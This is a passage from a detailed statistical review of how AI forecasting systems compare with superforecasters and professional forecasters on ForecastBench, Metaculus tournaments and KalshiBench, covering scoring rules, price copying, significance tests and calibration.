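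The other half are market questions from the prediction platforms Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One example is whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. Each question comes with a probability from its platform, based on market prices or the crowd's forecasts.

The organisers build each question set ten days before forecasts are due, which gives them time to survey people in the rounds that include humans. Developers get the questions only 24 hours before the deadline, so they have little time to game the test. The organisers score the forecasts as questions resolve. In the original design, while a market question was still open, they scored each forecast by its squared distance from the platform's latest crowd forecast. An entry could therefore do well by agreeing with the crowd before anyone knew whether the crowd was right.

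This design prevents leakage only if the forecasts are live. Researchers have also run systems on old ForecastBench rounds, where a web search might turn up the answer. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, cites one such result, a Brier score of 0.108 against 0.111 for the median superforecaster. This is one of several results that the review does not accept as conclusive.

ForecastBench has two main leaderboards. The baseline leaderboard is for models as their developers release them, without web search, other tools or market prices. The tournament leaderboard is for forecasting systems of any kind, so developers can add search, train models further or average several models, and the organisers supply the market price with each market question. New entries appear after 50 days, because the organisers found that it takes about that long for enough questions to resolve.

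A third, preliminary board ranks new models sooner by using only dataset questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* gives an example of why early results need care. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on that board, but by mid-April three of them ranked below.

### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

The superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024, and the models released since then have answered other sets. Raw Brier scores from different sets can't be compared, so the organisers adjust each score for the difficulty of the question.

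Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis based on the benchmark's published code and data, explains how this works for market questions on the tournament leaderboard. If f is the forecast, m the market price on the day forecasts were due, and o the outcome (1 or 0), then

adjusted score = (f − o)² − (m − o)².

A negative number means the forecaster did better than the market. The organisers average these scores and add a constant C, the market's average squared error over all the questions, which brings the result back to the usual scale. Finally they convert it to a Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, introduced in March 2026:

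Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100.

A perfect forecaster scores 100, one who always says 50% scores 50, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 0. Here is the calculation for two hypothetical forecasters who answered different market questions.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Own Brier score | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Market's Brier score on the same questions | 0.05 | 0.11 |
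| Adjusted score | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| After adding C = 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Brier Index | 70.0 | 73.5 |

Forecaster A has the better raw score but answered easier questions. B did better than the market and A did worse, so B gets the higher index.

Dataset questions have no market price, so the organisers estimate their difficulty from the scores of everyone who answered them. They use a statistical model that treats each score as the sum of a part due to the forecaster and a part due to the question. This lets them compare two forecasters who answered different questions, through a third who answered questions from both sets. For example, if the superforecasters beat an older model by 0.04 on the 2024 questions, and a new model beats that older model by 0.03 on questions from 2026, they would estimate that the new model is 0.01 behind the superforecasters.

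That inference holds only if the older model forecasts equally well in both years. Its forecasts may get worse as its knowledge becomes outdated, and the organisers exclude models from the estimate once they are more than a year past their training cutoff. The comparison then needs a longer chain of models, and each link adds some error.

The Brier Index is not strictly proper, as two readers, Ege Erdil and Jérémy Andréoletti, pointed out after Kučinskas and colleagues claimed that it was. On a single question with forecast f and outcome o, the index is 100 × (1 − |f − o|), so it rewards exaggeration, as absolute error does. This incentive shrinks quickly as the number of questions grows. In Kučinskas and colleagues' simulation with ten independent questions, the best report was already very close to the true probability. ForecastBench uses hundreds of questions, so the incentive hardly matters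 in practice.

Changes in C matter more to anyone following the leaderboard over time. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts dated from 2024 and their adjusted score had stayed at −0.0173. Dominus attributes the fall to C, which rose by 37% as harder questions entered the pool. Changes in C also alter the ratios between scores. In April, Good Judgment calculated that the best AI's error on market questions was about 50% larger than the superforecasters'. With August's value of C, the same gap would have been about 33%. The adjusted score is better to quote because it doesn't depend on C.

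### Results from 2024 to 2026

For the first comparison, Karger and colleagues recruited 39 superforecasters and 500 members of the public, and tested 17 models with a range of prompts. Everyone forecast the same 200 questions, so the scores could be compared without adjustment. The superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096, and the public's had 0.121. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122. A gap that large between it and the superforecasters would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.001). Claude's prompt included the market prices, and the best score by a model without them was 0.136. Giving models recent news articles did not improve their forecasts.

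By October 2025, language models were forecasting more accurately than the public. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that the public's median forecast had dropped from second place to 22nd within a year. The best model, GPT-4.5, had an adjusted score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). The superforecasters achieved 68% of the possible improvement over always answering 50%, and GPT-4.5 achieved 60%.

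The organisers then opened the tournament to outside developers, and xAI and a company called Cassi soon took joint second place. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds report in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that xAI gave a preview version of Grok 4.20 its normal search and coding tools, had it answer each question eight times, and averaged the answers. Cassi built a longer process that breaks the question into sub-questions, searches for recent information and discards what is irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and gives the final probability.

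| Published | Best AI entry | Its score | Superforecasters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.122 | 0.096 | 0.026 |
| October 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0.101 | 0.081 | 0.020 |
| March 2026 | Grok 4.20 preview and Cassi (tied) | 0.103 | 0.086 | 0.017 |

The first row gives raw Brier scores on shared questions, and the other rows give scores adjusted for question difficulty. The superforecasters made no new forecasts between October and March, so the change in their score can't reflect a change in their forecasting.

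In March the organisers extended the trend in a straight line and estimated that AI would match the superforecasters in May 2027, with a 95% confidence interval from April 2026 to May 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. That was earlier than the central estimate but within the interval. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. On the preliminary leaderboard, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on dataset questions.

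### What the July p-values show

The Institute tested the hypothesis that each system was as accurate as the superforecasters. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's entries, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. Each is the probability of a shortfall at least as large as the one measured if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. All four are above 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting the hypothesis.

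But a test with noisy data will often fail to reject equality even if there is a real gap. On the usual bell-curve approximation, the 0.14 for Google DeepMind means that its system trailed the superforecasters by about 1.1 standard errors, a standard error being the typical size of the chance error in the estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the true gap then runs from 0.9 standard errors in the system's favour to 3.0 in the superforecasters' favour. That interval includes both equality and a deficit nearly three times as large as the one measured.

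To show equality, the Institute would need to decide in advance what size of gap is too small to matter, then show that the whole confidence interval falls within that limit. The human data make this difficult. Half of the superforecasters' overall score comes from market questions, and by August 2026 only 57 of the ones they answered had resolved. Dominus calculated a 95% interval for their adjusted score on those questions. It is 0.034 wide, twice their overall lead over the best systems in March, and adding more AI forecasts won't narrow it.

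The Institute gave similar caveats. It said that the comparison relied on an extrapolation from 2024 that was becoming less reliable, and that the results might shift as more questions resolved and fitted parity better than AI superiority. The gap had also been closing for two years, which makes parity more plausible than the p-values alone would. "Likely reached parity" seems fair if parity means that nobody can now tell which side is better.

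Not all later accounts kept that qualification. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, explained that parity meant statistically indistinguishable. But by November, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* stated that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance", citing ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup, another forecasting contest, as examples.

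We would learn more from a new round of human forecasts than from further analysis of the old one. The Institute promised a new round for fall 2026, along with updated dataset questions and questions answered with quantiles instead of a single probability. It appears not to have published results from that round by the start of December 2026, so the human forecasts in the comparison still date from July 2024.

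### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, had already criticised the benchmark in April, and it replied to the parity claim in July. The company has a commercial interest in whether models match superforecasters, but readers can check most of its objections against the published design.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* mainly objects that the Institute compared AI systems that keep improving with humans who "left the track two years ago". The Institute concedes the statistical part of this objection. The rest is that people may have improved too, especially because they can now use AI, but the 2024 data can't show whether they have.

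Good Judgment also says that the superforecasters worked "largely alone", although research on forecasting tournaments has found that teams do better. They did work alone at first, on 20 questions each, but about halfway through the nine days Karger and colleagues moved them to a group stage, where they could see each other's forecasts and reasons and discuss the questions. Good Judgment has a stronger case about the number of forecasters. On average, eight superforecasters answered each question, and some questions had only three, whereas Good Judgment says it typically uses at least 16, who also update their forecasts as news arrives.

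A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* objected that the comparison was too generous to the humans, because it matched a single model against the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any one member. That was a good point about GPT-4.5 in 2025, but it applies less to the leading systems of 2026, since xAI averages eight answers and Cassi combines several models.

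The Institute treats market questions as the better test of human-like skill because they often require judgement about one-off events. Good Judgment's third objection is that many of them are dataset questions "in market clothing". It cites two of the Institute's own examples, whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Anyone with sports or climate statistics can make a reasonable forecast on either. The company doesn't say what share of market questions are like this. Dominus found a related problem. About half of the market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, so the crowd considers them nearly settled.

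Good Judgment adds that developers now know the dataset templates and can prepare for them, while the superforecasters were seeing them for the first time. It also cites professional forecasters' large lead over AI in Metaculus tournaments, but Wilson (2026) has since found, in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, that the lead was no longer statistically significant.

### Copied prices

Finally, Good Judgment complained that the July announcement did not address a problem the organisers had reported themselves. On the market questions in October 2025, GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. It matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and its median difference from the price was half a percentage point. Several other models did much the same. Bastani and colleagues concluded that GPT-4.5's first place among models on market questions showed little about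 its forecasting ability.

A model can get an excellent record by copying market prices. If it repeats the prices of a well-calibrated market, it will have exactly the market's calibration, discrimination and Brier score. Its record would be the same whether it would have said 40% or 95% without seeing the price, and a much weaker model that also copied would get the same record.

The copied forecasts do contain information about events, but it came from the prompt. Copying isn't necessarily dishonest, since somebody who knows little about a subject may sensibly adopt the market's estimate. But a model that weighed that estimate against its other information and accepted it would get the same score as a model that ignored its other information.

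The superforecasters saw market prices too. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." As a final step, Cassi's system compares its forecast with the market price and lets a model revise the forecast if the two differ a lot. This step improved the system's Brier score by nearly 0.01, more than half of its gap with the superforecasters at the time.

To test how well models forecast by themselves, the organisers run their own set of models on identical questions with and without the market price. Dominus compared 2,916 such pairs. Without the price, the models' median Brier Index on market questions was 51.5, close to the 50 that always answering 50% would score. With the price, it was 68.1. Simply repeating the supplied price would have scored 70.9, which Dominus calls the copier line. Seeing the price therefore raised the models' scores by about 16 points, but on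 average their forecasts were slightly worse than the price itself.

These models had no search tools, so the result doesn't show how systems like Cassi's or xAI's would do without prices. A forecast close to the market price also doesn't prove that the model copied it. When the price is 1%, a forecaster who reaches 1% independently gives the same answer as one who copied, and many of ForecastBench's questions are like this. The baseline leaderboard, which leaves prices out, gives better evidence of a model's own judgement, but the Institute told Dominus that it plans to retire that leaderboard.

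### Whether any entry beats the price

If forecasters start from the market price, they may still improve on it. In August 2026, Dominus tested whether forecasters beat the market price, using the 527 entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions. The superforecasters beat it by 0.0173 on the adjusted score (p = 0.017), and Cassi's May entry beat it by 0.0220 (p = 0.004). Either result would be statistically significant on its own.

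However, hundreds of tests will produce some impressive results by luck. If all 527 entries were exactly as good as the market, about 13 would appear to beat it at the usual 95% level. Most were in fact clearly worse than the market, so they had almost no chance of a lucky win. Dominus counts 90 that might plausibly have been as good as the market. About two of those 90 would appear to beat it by luck alone, and two did.

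The standard correction for this, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false findings, here to 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the kth with 0.05 × k/527. The smallest must be below about 0.0001 to pass on its own, and a p-value of 0.004 can pass only if at least 43 entries have comparably strong results. Only one other entry had a p-value below 0.02. After the correction, no entry reliably beat the market, and 442 were reliably worse.

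Dominus argues that the two uncorrected p-values are still fair to use because other people had singled out Cassi and the superforecasters before the analysis. This is convincing for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's reference group from the start. It is much less convincing for Cassi, which the Institute singled out for its high rank on market questions, a rank based largely on the same data. The best of several hundred entries probably owes its rank to luck as well as skill, so its score on new questions will tend to be worse.

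The summary that nobody beat the price "they were shown" is also slightly overstated. The adjusted score uses the price on the due date, which had a Brier score of 0.077. The price in the prompt was ten days older and less accurate, with a score of 0.084. An entry could therefore have improved on the supplied price without beating the newer one. On the published leaderboard, 69 of 273 entries were above the copier line, which uses the supplied price, though Dominus did not test how many were there by luck.

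An entry can also add information without beating the market price, if combining the two gives a better forecast than the price alone. In the preprint *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, Vaticinus Research (2026) measured this over 25 ForecastBench rounds. The group first predicted outcomes from the price alone, then added the model's forecast and recorded how much the average log score improved. The improvement was about 0.001, equivalent to raising the probability given to the actual outcome from 50% to 50.05%, and it did not grow between 2024 and 2026. For superforecasters it was about 0.09, equivalent to going from 50% to nearly 55%, but that figure comes from 23 people in the only human round. The group, which develops forecasting systems itself, also found that systems with search tools did somewhat better, but it calls that signal fragile.

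Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, found a larger contribution when models forecast without seeing an outside estimate. They used 4,974 questions, some of them from ForecastBench, and four open models without search. If d is the model's forecast minus the outside forecast, and e is the outside forecast minus the outcome, the most that mixing in the model can reduce the Brier score is

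(average of d × e)² / (average of d²).

So a model helps if its disagreements with the crowd tend to correlate with the crowd's errors. A model that always copies the crowd has d = 0 and contributes nothing. After calibration, the best single model had a Brier score 25% worse than the outside forecast, but a weighted combination of all four models with the outside forecast scored 3.4% better than the outside forecast alone. When the models could see the outside forecast, the value they could add fell by about half, from 0.00153 to 0.00072. The models therefore had some information of their own but reported less of it when they could see the outside forecast. The questions had already resolved when the models answered, so some leakage is possible, but it wouldn't easily explain why seeing the outside forecast reduced their contribution.

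### What the benchmark publishes on calibration

ForecastBench is mainly a test of accuracy. Karger and colleagues present their main results as Brier scores, and the leaderboard ranks entries by the Brier Index, overall and for each type of question. Both measures combine calibration and discrimination, and the difficulty adjustment doesn't separate them. If a system matched the superforecasters, its rank would not show whether its probabilities were cautious and well calibrated or better informed but overconfident.

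In the organisers' report on the first outside entries, Bastani and colleagues write that Cassi applies no statistical correction to its forecasts because it finds current models already broadly well calibrated. This is a developer's impression, given without figures, and Cassi's system consults market prices.

The Institute also publishes the forecasts and outcomes, so outsiders can measure calibration themselves. To test the models' own judgement, they should leave out the market questions on which models saw prices. They should also not count the eight forecasts on one dataset question as eight independent tests, because a series that rises sharply in the first month will often still be higher after three months.

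There is enough data to do this for the models, but hardly enough for the superforecasters. Sorting their 57 resolved market questions into ten equal groups would leave about six in each, far too few to tell miscalibration from chance. Until the Institute publishes a larger round of human forecasts, nobody can say with much confidence whether the best systems are better or worse calibrated than superforecasters on these questions.

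## The Metaculus tournaments: bots against professional forecasters

Metaculus, which supplies some of ForecastBench's questions, runs tournaments in which people and AI systems forecast the same events at the same time. The AI systems cannot see the people's forecasts. The tournaments largely avoid two problems with ForecastBench: it compares today's AI systems with human forecasts from July 2024, and many of those systems can see market prices.

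Metaculus started its AI Benchmarking Series in 2024 and now calls it FutureEval. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) describes a main tournament every four months, in which developers enter bots (automated forecasting systems) for a share of $50,000. Metaculus also picks a panel of professional forecasters, based on their track record and clear reasoning, to answer some of the same questions.

### The spring 2026 tournament

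Between January and April 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions that Metaculus could later score. A new question opened every two hours and closed after 90 minutes. Just over half were yes/no questions, such as whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. The others asked for probabilities for each of several options or for the possible values of a quantity, such as Tesla's first-quarter deliveries.

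Metaculus also gave 99 of the questions, chosen mostly at random, to ten professional forecasters. They had three days for each question and could read and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes of that period and could not see anything the professionals had written. To prevent the kind of copying seen on ForecastBench, Metaculus also tries to avoid questions that closely match ones on other forecasting sites. Some copying is still possible, since three of the thirteen winning developers who answered a survey in late 2024 had their bots look for related forecasts elsewhere.

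The main comparison is between a team of ten bots and a team of professional forecasters. For yes/no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. Metaculus chose the bots by their total score on the questions that the professionals did not answer, a procedure that Metaculus' *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* compares to a qualifying tournament.

Choosing the team's bots by their scores on the shared questions would have overstated their skill. Over 99 questions, luck typically moves a bot's average score by three or four points. If all 173 bots were equally good, the ten luckiest would score about seven points above their true level, and a team made up of them would carry some of this luck into the comparison. Picking the team on separate questions avoids this problem, because luck on one set of questions doesn't carry over to another.

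### Peer scores and head-to-head scores

If the bot team gave probability b to what actually happened, and the professionals gave it probability p, then

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(b / p).

The score is the difference between the two teams' log scores, multiplied by 100. A negative score means the professionals did better. For example, on a December 2024 question comparing temperatures in Miami and Anchorage, the bots gave the event a 12% chance and the professionals gave it 86%. The event happened, so the bots scored −197. For questions about quantities, the formula compares how much probability density each team placed at the true value.

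A peer score is the average of a forecaster's head-to-head scores against everyone else who answered the question. Zero means average accuracy among those forecasters, and the peer scores on each question add up to zero. Metaculus mostly uses the "spot" version, which counts only the forecast standing when the question closes. Both versions are proper, like the log score, because a forecaster's report does not affect other forecasters' log scores.

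### From −20 to −1.25

| Tournament | Bots in team | Shared questions | Bots' average score | 95% interval | Yes/no questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 9 | 113 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | 1 | 96 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | 10 | 96 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | −9.8 |
| Q2 2025 | 10 | 93 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | −14.8 |
| Spring 2026 | 10 | 99 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | −2.5 |

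On yes/no questions, an average of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 82% as much probability as the professionals did, because e^(−0.20) is about 0.82. An average of −1.25 corresponds to 99%, with an interval from 95% to 102%.

Metaculus suggests another way to picture these scores, using events that are really coin flips and a forecaster who knows this and always says 50%. A rival who randomly said either 21% or 79% would average about −20 against that forecaster, while one who randomly said 42% or 58% would average about −1.3.

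The fall to −20 in 2025 does not show that bots got worse. Metaculus added multiple-choice and numeric questions that year, and the bots did very badly on multiple choice, scoring −37.5 in the first quarter. Metaculus says the new formats may partly explain the professionals' larger lead. On yes/no questions alone, the bots' scores show no clear trend up to mid-2025.

Individual bots were probably improving, because a Metaculus bot that ran GPT-4o with nearly the same prompt throughout fell from 4th place out of 55 in the first tournament to 82nd out of 96 in the fourth. Metaculus suspects that the professionals improved too, and those it asked credited learning to work as a team more than AI tools.

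The change between Q2 2025 and spring 2026 is much harder to explain away. The two intervals do not overlap, and Metaculus drew the shared questions largely at random both times. The later set had fewer multiple-choice questions, but this accounts for little of the change. With the 2026 mix of questions and its 2025 average on each type, the 2025 team would have scored about −18.7. The 2026 questions could still have been easier in some other way. When an outcome is nearly certain, both teams predict it confidently and the score is close to zero, even if one team knows more.

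The professionals' remaining lead was not statistically significant (one-sided p = 0.247), and Wilson found no significant lead in the summer 2026 tournament either. The interval here is narrow enough to be informative, unlike the evidence for parity on ForecastBench. The bots' true shortfall, measured in the same way as the 82% and 99% above, is unlikely to be more than about 5%. A gap that small would make the two practically equal for many uses.

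The professionals beat the bots on 64% of the questions. If each team had an even chance on every question, a split that lopsided would occur less than 1% of the time. But a forecaster can win most of the questions and still score worse on average. Suppose each event has an 80% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 80% while another exaggerates and says 85%. On average, the second forecaster wins four questions out of five by 6 points each and loses the fifth by 29, which leaves it behind overall. The professionals may have won often by small margins for a similar reason, since their forecasts in the 2024 tournaments were further from 50% than the bots' were.

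A few questions can also move the average a lot. In late 2024 the bot team was a single entry, pgodzinai, which gave Nvidia a 3% chance of ending the year as the world's most valuable company. Its comments put Nvidia's value at $1.2 trillion, when the true figure was $3.6 trillion. The professionals had the right figure and gave Nvidia a 72% chance. Nvidia did not finish first, so the bot earned 124 points for a forecast based on the wrong figure. That raised its tournament average by about 1.3 points, roughly the gap between the teams in spring 2026.

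### Individuals against individuals

Metaculus also ranked each professional and bot individually on the 99 shared questions in spring. Nine of the ten professionals finished above every bot. The two best bots, GreeneiBot2 and Preseen-Atlas, narrowly beat the tenth.

This ranking uses total points, so it penalises bots that missed questions because of crashes or badly formatted answers. One bot, Preseen-Chestnut, answered only 71 questions and came 15th, although its average score was higher than those of six professionals. Its 95% interval ran from 11 to 35, so the high average may be luck. Professionals still dominate on average scores, but less completely than on totals.

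Pooling forecasts may help bots more than it helps professionals, which would explain the difference between the individual and team results. Against the professional team, the top bot alone scored −4.51, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. The professionals had already read each other's forecasts, so each forecast partly drew on the group, and taking the median probably added less. The −4.51 is more relevant to deciding whether to rely on a particular bot, because the ten-bot team exists only in Metaculus's analysis. The bot team's score got worse once it grew much beyond ten bots.

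### Many models, one prompt

Most bots combine a model with their developer's own search tools, prompts and adjustments, so their scores can't show which model forecasts best. Metaculus therefore entered 65 bots of its own, all with the same prompt. Nearly all of them searched for news, made five forecasts and submitted a combination of them. In the prompt, Metaculus instructed the model to write down, before answering, how much time was left, what would happen if nothing changed, one scenario that would lead to Yes and one that would lead to No. Metaculus also told the model that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo.

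GPT-5.1 at its high reasoning setting came first with an average peer score of 11.3, measured against the other Metaculus bots. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed with 8.9, GPT-5.2 with 8.6 and o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, with 8.5. The uncertainty intervals overlap heavily, so the ranking is weak evidence that any of these four forecasts better than the others.

The effect of reasoning is clearer. Metaculus entered eight models twice, once at a standard setting and once with more reasoning, and the version with more reasoning scored better every time. If the extra reasoning made no difference, the probability of this result would be about 0.004. That overstates the evidence somewhat, because all eight pairs answered the same questions. GPT-5.1 scored 11.3 with more reasoning and 4.6 at the standard setting, a large difference that amounts to giving the actual outcome about 7% more probability.

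A year earlier, more reasoning had helped o1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, but o3 did worse at its high reasoning setting than at its ordinary one. Peer scores combine calibration and discrimination, so neither result shows which of the two the extra reasoning affected.

The fixed-prompt bots have also fallen in the rankings. The best of them came second out of 96 in Q2 2025 and 18th out of 173 in spring 2026. Some of this is due to newer models, since outside developers could switch models during the season while Metaculus did not change its own bots. But Metaculus also attributes some of it to better engineering around the models. A high rank is therefore evidence about the whole forecasting system, and weaker evidence about the underlying model than it used to be.

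### Calibration and discrimination

For the 2024 tournaments, Metaculus measured the two parts of accuracy, calibration and discrimination, separately. It drew calibration curves for the bots and the professionals by sorting each group's forecasts into five equal groups. It measured discrimination as the average forecast on questions that resolved Yes minus the average forecast on those that resolved No.

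In the first tournament, according to Metaculus' *Can AI Outpredict Humans?*, the bots were biased towards Yes. In one group of questions, their forecasts averaged 29% and the events happened 12% of the time. In the professionals' highest group, forecasts averaged 83% and the events happened 72% of the time. With only about twenty questions in a group, chance could explain either gap. The bots' calibration curve as a whole ran below the diagonal, which is stronger evidence of bias.

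The larger difference was in discrimination, which was 21 percentage points for the bots and 36 for the professionals.

In the second tournament, both sides looked well calibrated, but the professionals still discriminated better, scoring 44 points to pgodzinai's 26. The top fifth of pgodzinai's forecasts put the probability of Yes at 76% on average, compared with 87% for the professionals' top fifth. The bottom fifths averaged 7% and 2%, respectively.

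The bot's good calibration may be partly due to its developer, Phil Godzin. In his prompt, he told the models that they had been overconfident in the past and that 35% of Metaculus questions resolve Yes. He then discarded the two most extreme of eight forecasts and averaged the rest. The bot's record is therefore weak evidence that the models would report calibrated probabilities without this prompting and averaging.

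Bots in general still had room for correction in 2025. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports the effect of Platt scaling, a standard method that replaces a forecast q with a corrected forecast r:

ln(r / (1 − r)) = A + B × ln(q / (1 − q)).

The constant A shifts all the forecasts up or down, and a B below 1 pulls them towards 50%. The method improved the Brier scores of bots' forecasts on yes/no questions from the first half of 2025 by 0.016 on average, which is how much the bots had been losing through miscalibration alone. Removing an error of about 13 percentage points from every forecast would have the same effect.

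The spring 2026 analysis reports overall scores but no calibration curves or discrimination figures, so it is unclear how the bots caught up. Better calibration alone probably wasn't enough, because pgodzinai was already well calibrated in 2024 and still scored −8.9. The bots most likely became better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not.

### An AI system wins the Metaculus Cup

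Metaculus also runs the Metaculus Cup, an open contest for people and bots. In September 2026 an AI system won it for the first time, and others came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, the Hindustan Times reported. The winning developer, Jeffrey Liang, said he spent less than 150 hours on his bot. It finished ahead of entries from four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. In an earlier Cup that year, people took the top two places and an AI system came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

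The win is consistent with the spring result but is weaker evidence. A Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part in who comes first among hundreds of entrants. The bot team in the paired comparison, by contrast, had to qualify on other questions first. Metaculus also selected its professionals for their records, while Cup entrants are not necessarily the best forecasters available.

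The Cup also measures something slightly different, because entrants can revise their forecasts while a question is open, and those who are closest for longest earn the most points. This rewards frequent updating, which software can do easily but people find tedious. After the first few days, entrants can also see the crowd's forecast, so their scores may partly reflect the crowd's skill.

A bot's rank can be accurate but misleading. In the spring 2026 Cup, a Metaculus bot running Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked 33rd against 1,130 people, which put it in the top 3%. But most of those people answered only some of the questions. Against the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of them, the bot still ranked 33rd, which put it in the lower half.

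### Why prizes by rank reward exaggeration

Although peer scores are proper, a forecaster who mainly wants to finish first may do better by exaggerating.

Suppose ten forecasters compete on one question, the lowest Brier score wins the only prize, and all ten believe the event has a 70% chance. If everyone reports 70%, they tie, and each has a one in ten chance of the prize. Suppose one of them reports 75% instead. If the event happens, that forecaster scores 0.0625 against the others' 0.09 and wins. If it doesn't, one of the others wins. The exaggeration makes the forecaster's expected Brier score worse by 0.0025 but raises its chance of winning from 10% to 70%.

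In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) showed that forecasters who care about beating their rivals have reason to report more extreme probabilities than they believe, even under a proper scoring rule. But someone with a comfortable lead near the end of a contest can protect it by copying the nearest rival, because two identical forecasts cannot change the gap.

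Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2018) proposed a remedy in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*. The organisers hold a lottery for each question, in which a better score gives a better chance of winning, and the prize goes to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the odds are set correctly and the events are independent, forecasters have the best chance of winning the prize when they report their beliefs honestly. However, chance plays a larger part in deciding the winner.

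Metaculus reduces the problem in the Cup by dividing the $5,000 human prize pool in proportion to points, so there is no sudden jump in prize money between first and second place. But entrants don't owe money for a negative score, so someone who expects to finish near zero has little to lose by gambling, and the winner still gets the publicity.

It isn't clear how much developers exaggerate their bots' forecasts in practice. The log score heavily penalizes confident mistakes, and 38% of the winning developers in a fall 2025 survey capped their bots' forecasts to keep them away from 0% and 100%. Among the winners, those who used caps tended to score higher. But a developer who needed a long shot to reach first place might make forecasts more extreme instead.

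### Spikes on whole numbers

Some developers found a way to gain points from the format of the questions. Metaculus had set up certain numerical questions as if the answer could be any value in a range, when only whole numbers were possible. One was how many commercial aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month. Some bots put all their probability on whole numbers, which produces a curve with many spikes that Metaculus calls a porcupine distribution.

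To see why this raises a forecaster's score, suppose the scoring system divides the range into narrow cells, two for every whole number. Two forecasters both think there is a 10% chance of exactly 52 deliveries. One draws a smooth curve, which puts 5% in the cell containing 52 and 5% in the empty cell beside it. The other puts the full 10% in the cell containing 52. If Airbus delivers 52, the second forecaster scores about 69 points more (100 × ln 2), although both held the same belief about the number of deliveries.

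The spiked forecast is honest, because Airbus can't deliver half an aircraft and spikes at whole numbers describe the forecaster's belief better than a smooth curve does. But bots have an unfair advantage in submitting one, since they send their distributions as lists of numbers, while people have to shape a curve by clicking on a screen. When Metaculus finds such a question, it removes the advantage by converting the question to a discrete format with a separate probability for each possible count.

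This matters for the comparison with professionals because, in spring 2026, the bot team beat them only on questions about quantities. It scored 3.5 on the continuous ones, against −2.5 on yes/no questions and −5.0 on multiple choice. The developer of GreeneiBot2, which won the bot tournament and was on the team, says it builds spikes into some of its distributions. If Metaculus missed any questions that needed converting, they may have helped the bots a little. Without any questions about quantities, the bots' average would be about −2.8, still far closer to the professionals than in any earlier tournament.

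## KalshiBench and other tests on events that have already resolved

ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments mainly measure accuracy, and their organisers have to wait for events to happen. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced KalshiBench, a calibration test that gives results at once because the events have already resolved. Its questions come from Kalshi, a regulated American exchange where people trade contracts on future events.

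Nel drew 300 yes/no questions at random from those that closed after 1 October 2025, which the paper treats as the latest training cutoff among the five models tested. Nearly half were about sports or politics. Nel gave the models no search tools or market prices. In the prompt, Nel instructed them to be calibrated and explained what that meant.

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE | Wrong when over 90% confident |
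|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 0.227 | 0.120 | 20.8% |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 0.347 | 0.298 | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 0.346 | 0.297 | 32.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 0.433 | 0.395 | 27.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 0.339 | 0.284 | 14.7% |

About 40% of the questions resolved Yes, so always forecasting 40% would give a Brier score of 0.24. On these figures, only Claude Opus 4.5 beat that score. Nel concluded that all five models were overconfident. Nel also concluded that extra reasoning made calibration worse, because GPT-5.2, which ran at its highest reasoning setting, had the largest ECE.

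This is a small study by a single author, and newer models have replaced all five that it tested. It also seems to contain a scoring error that changes several of its conclusions.

### A probable scoring error

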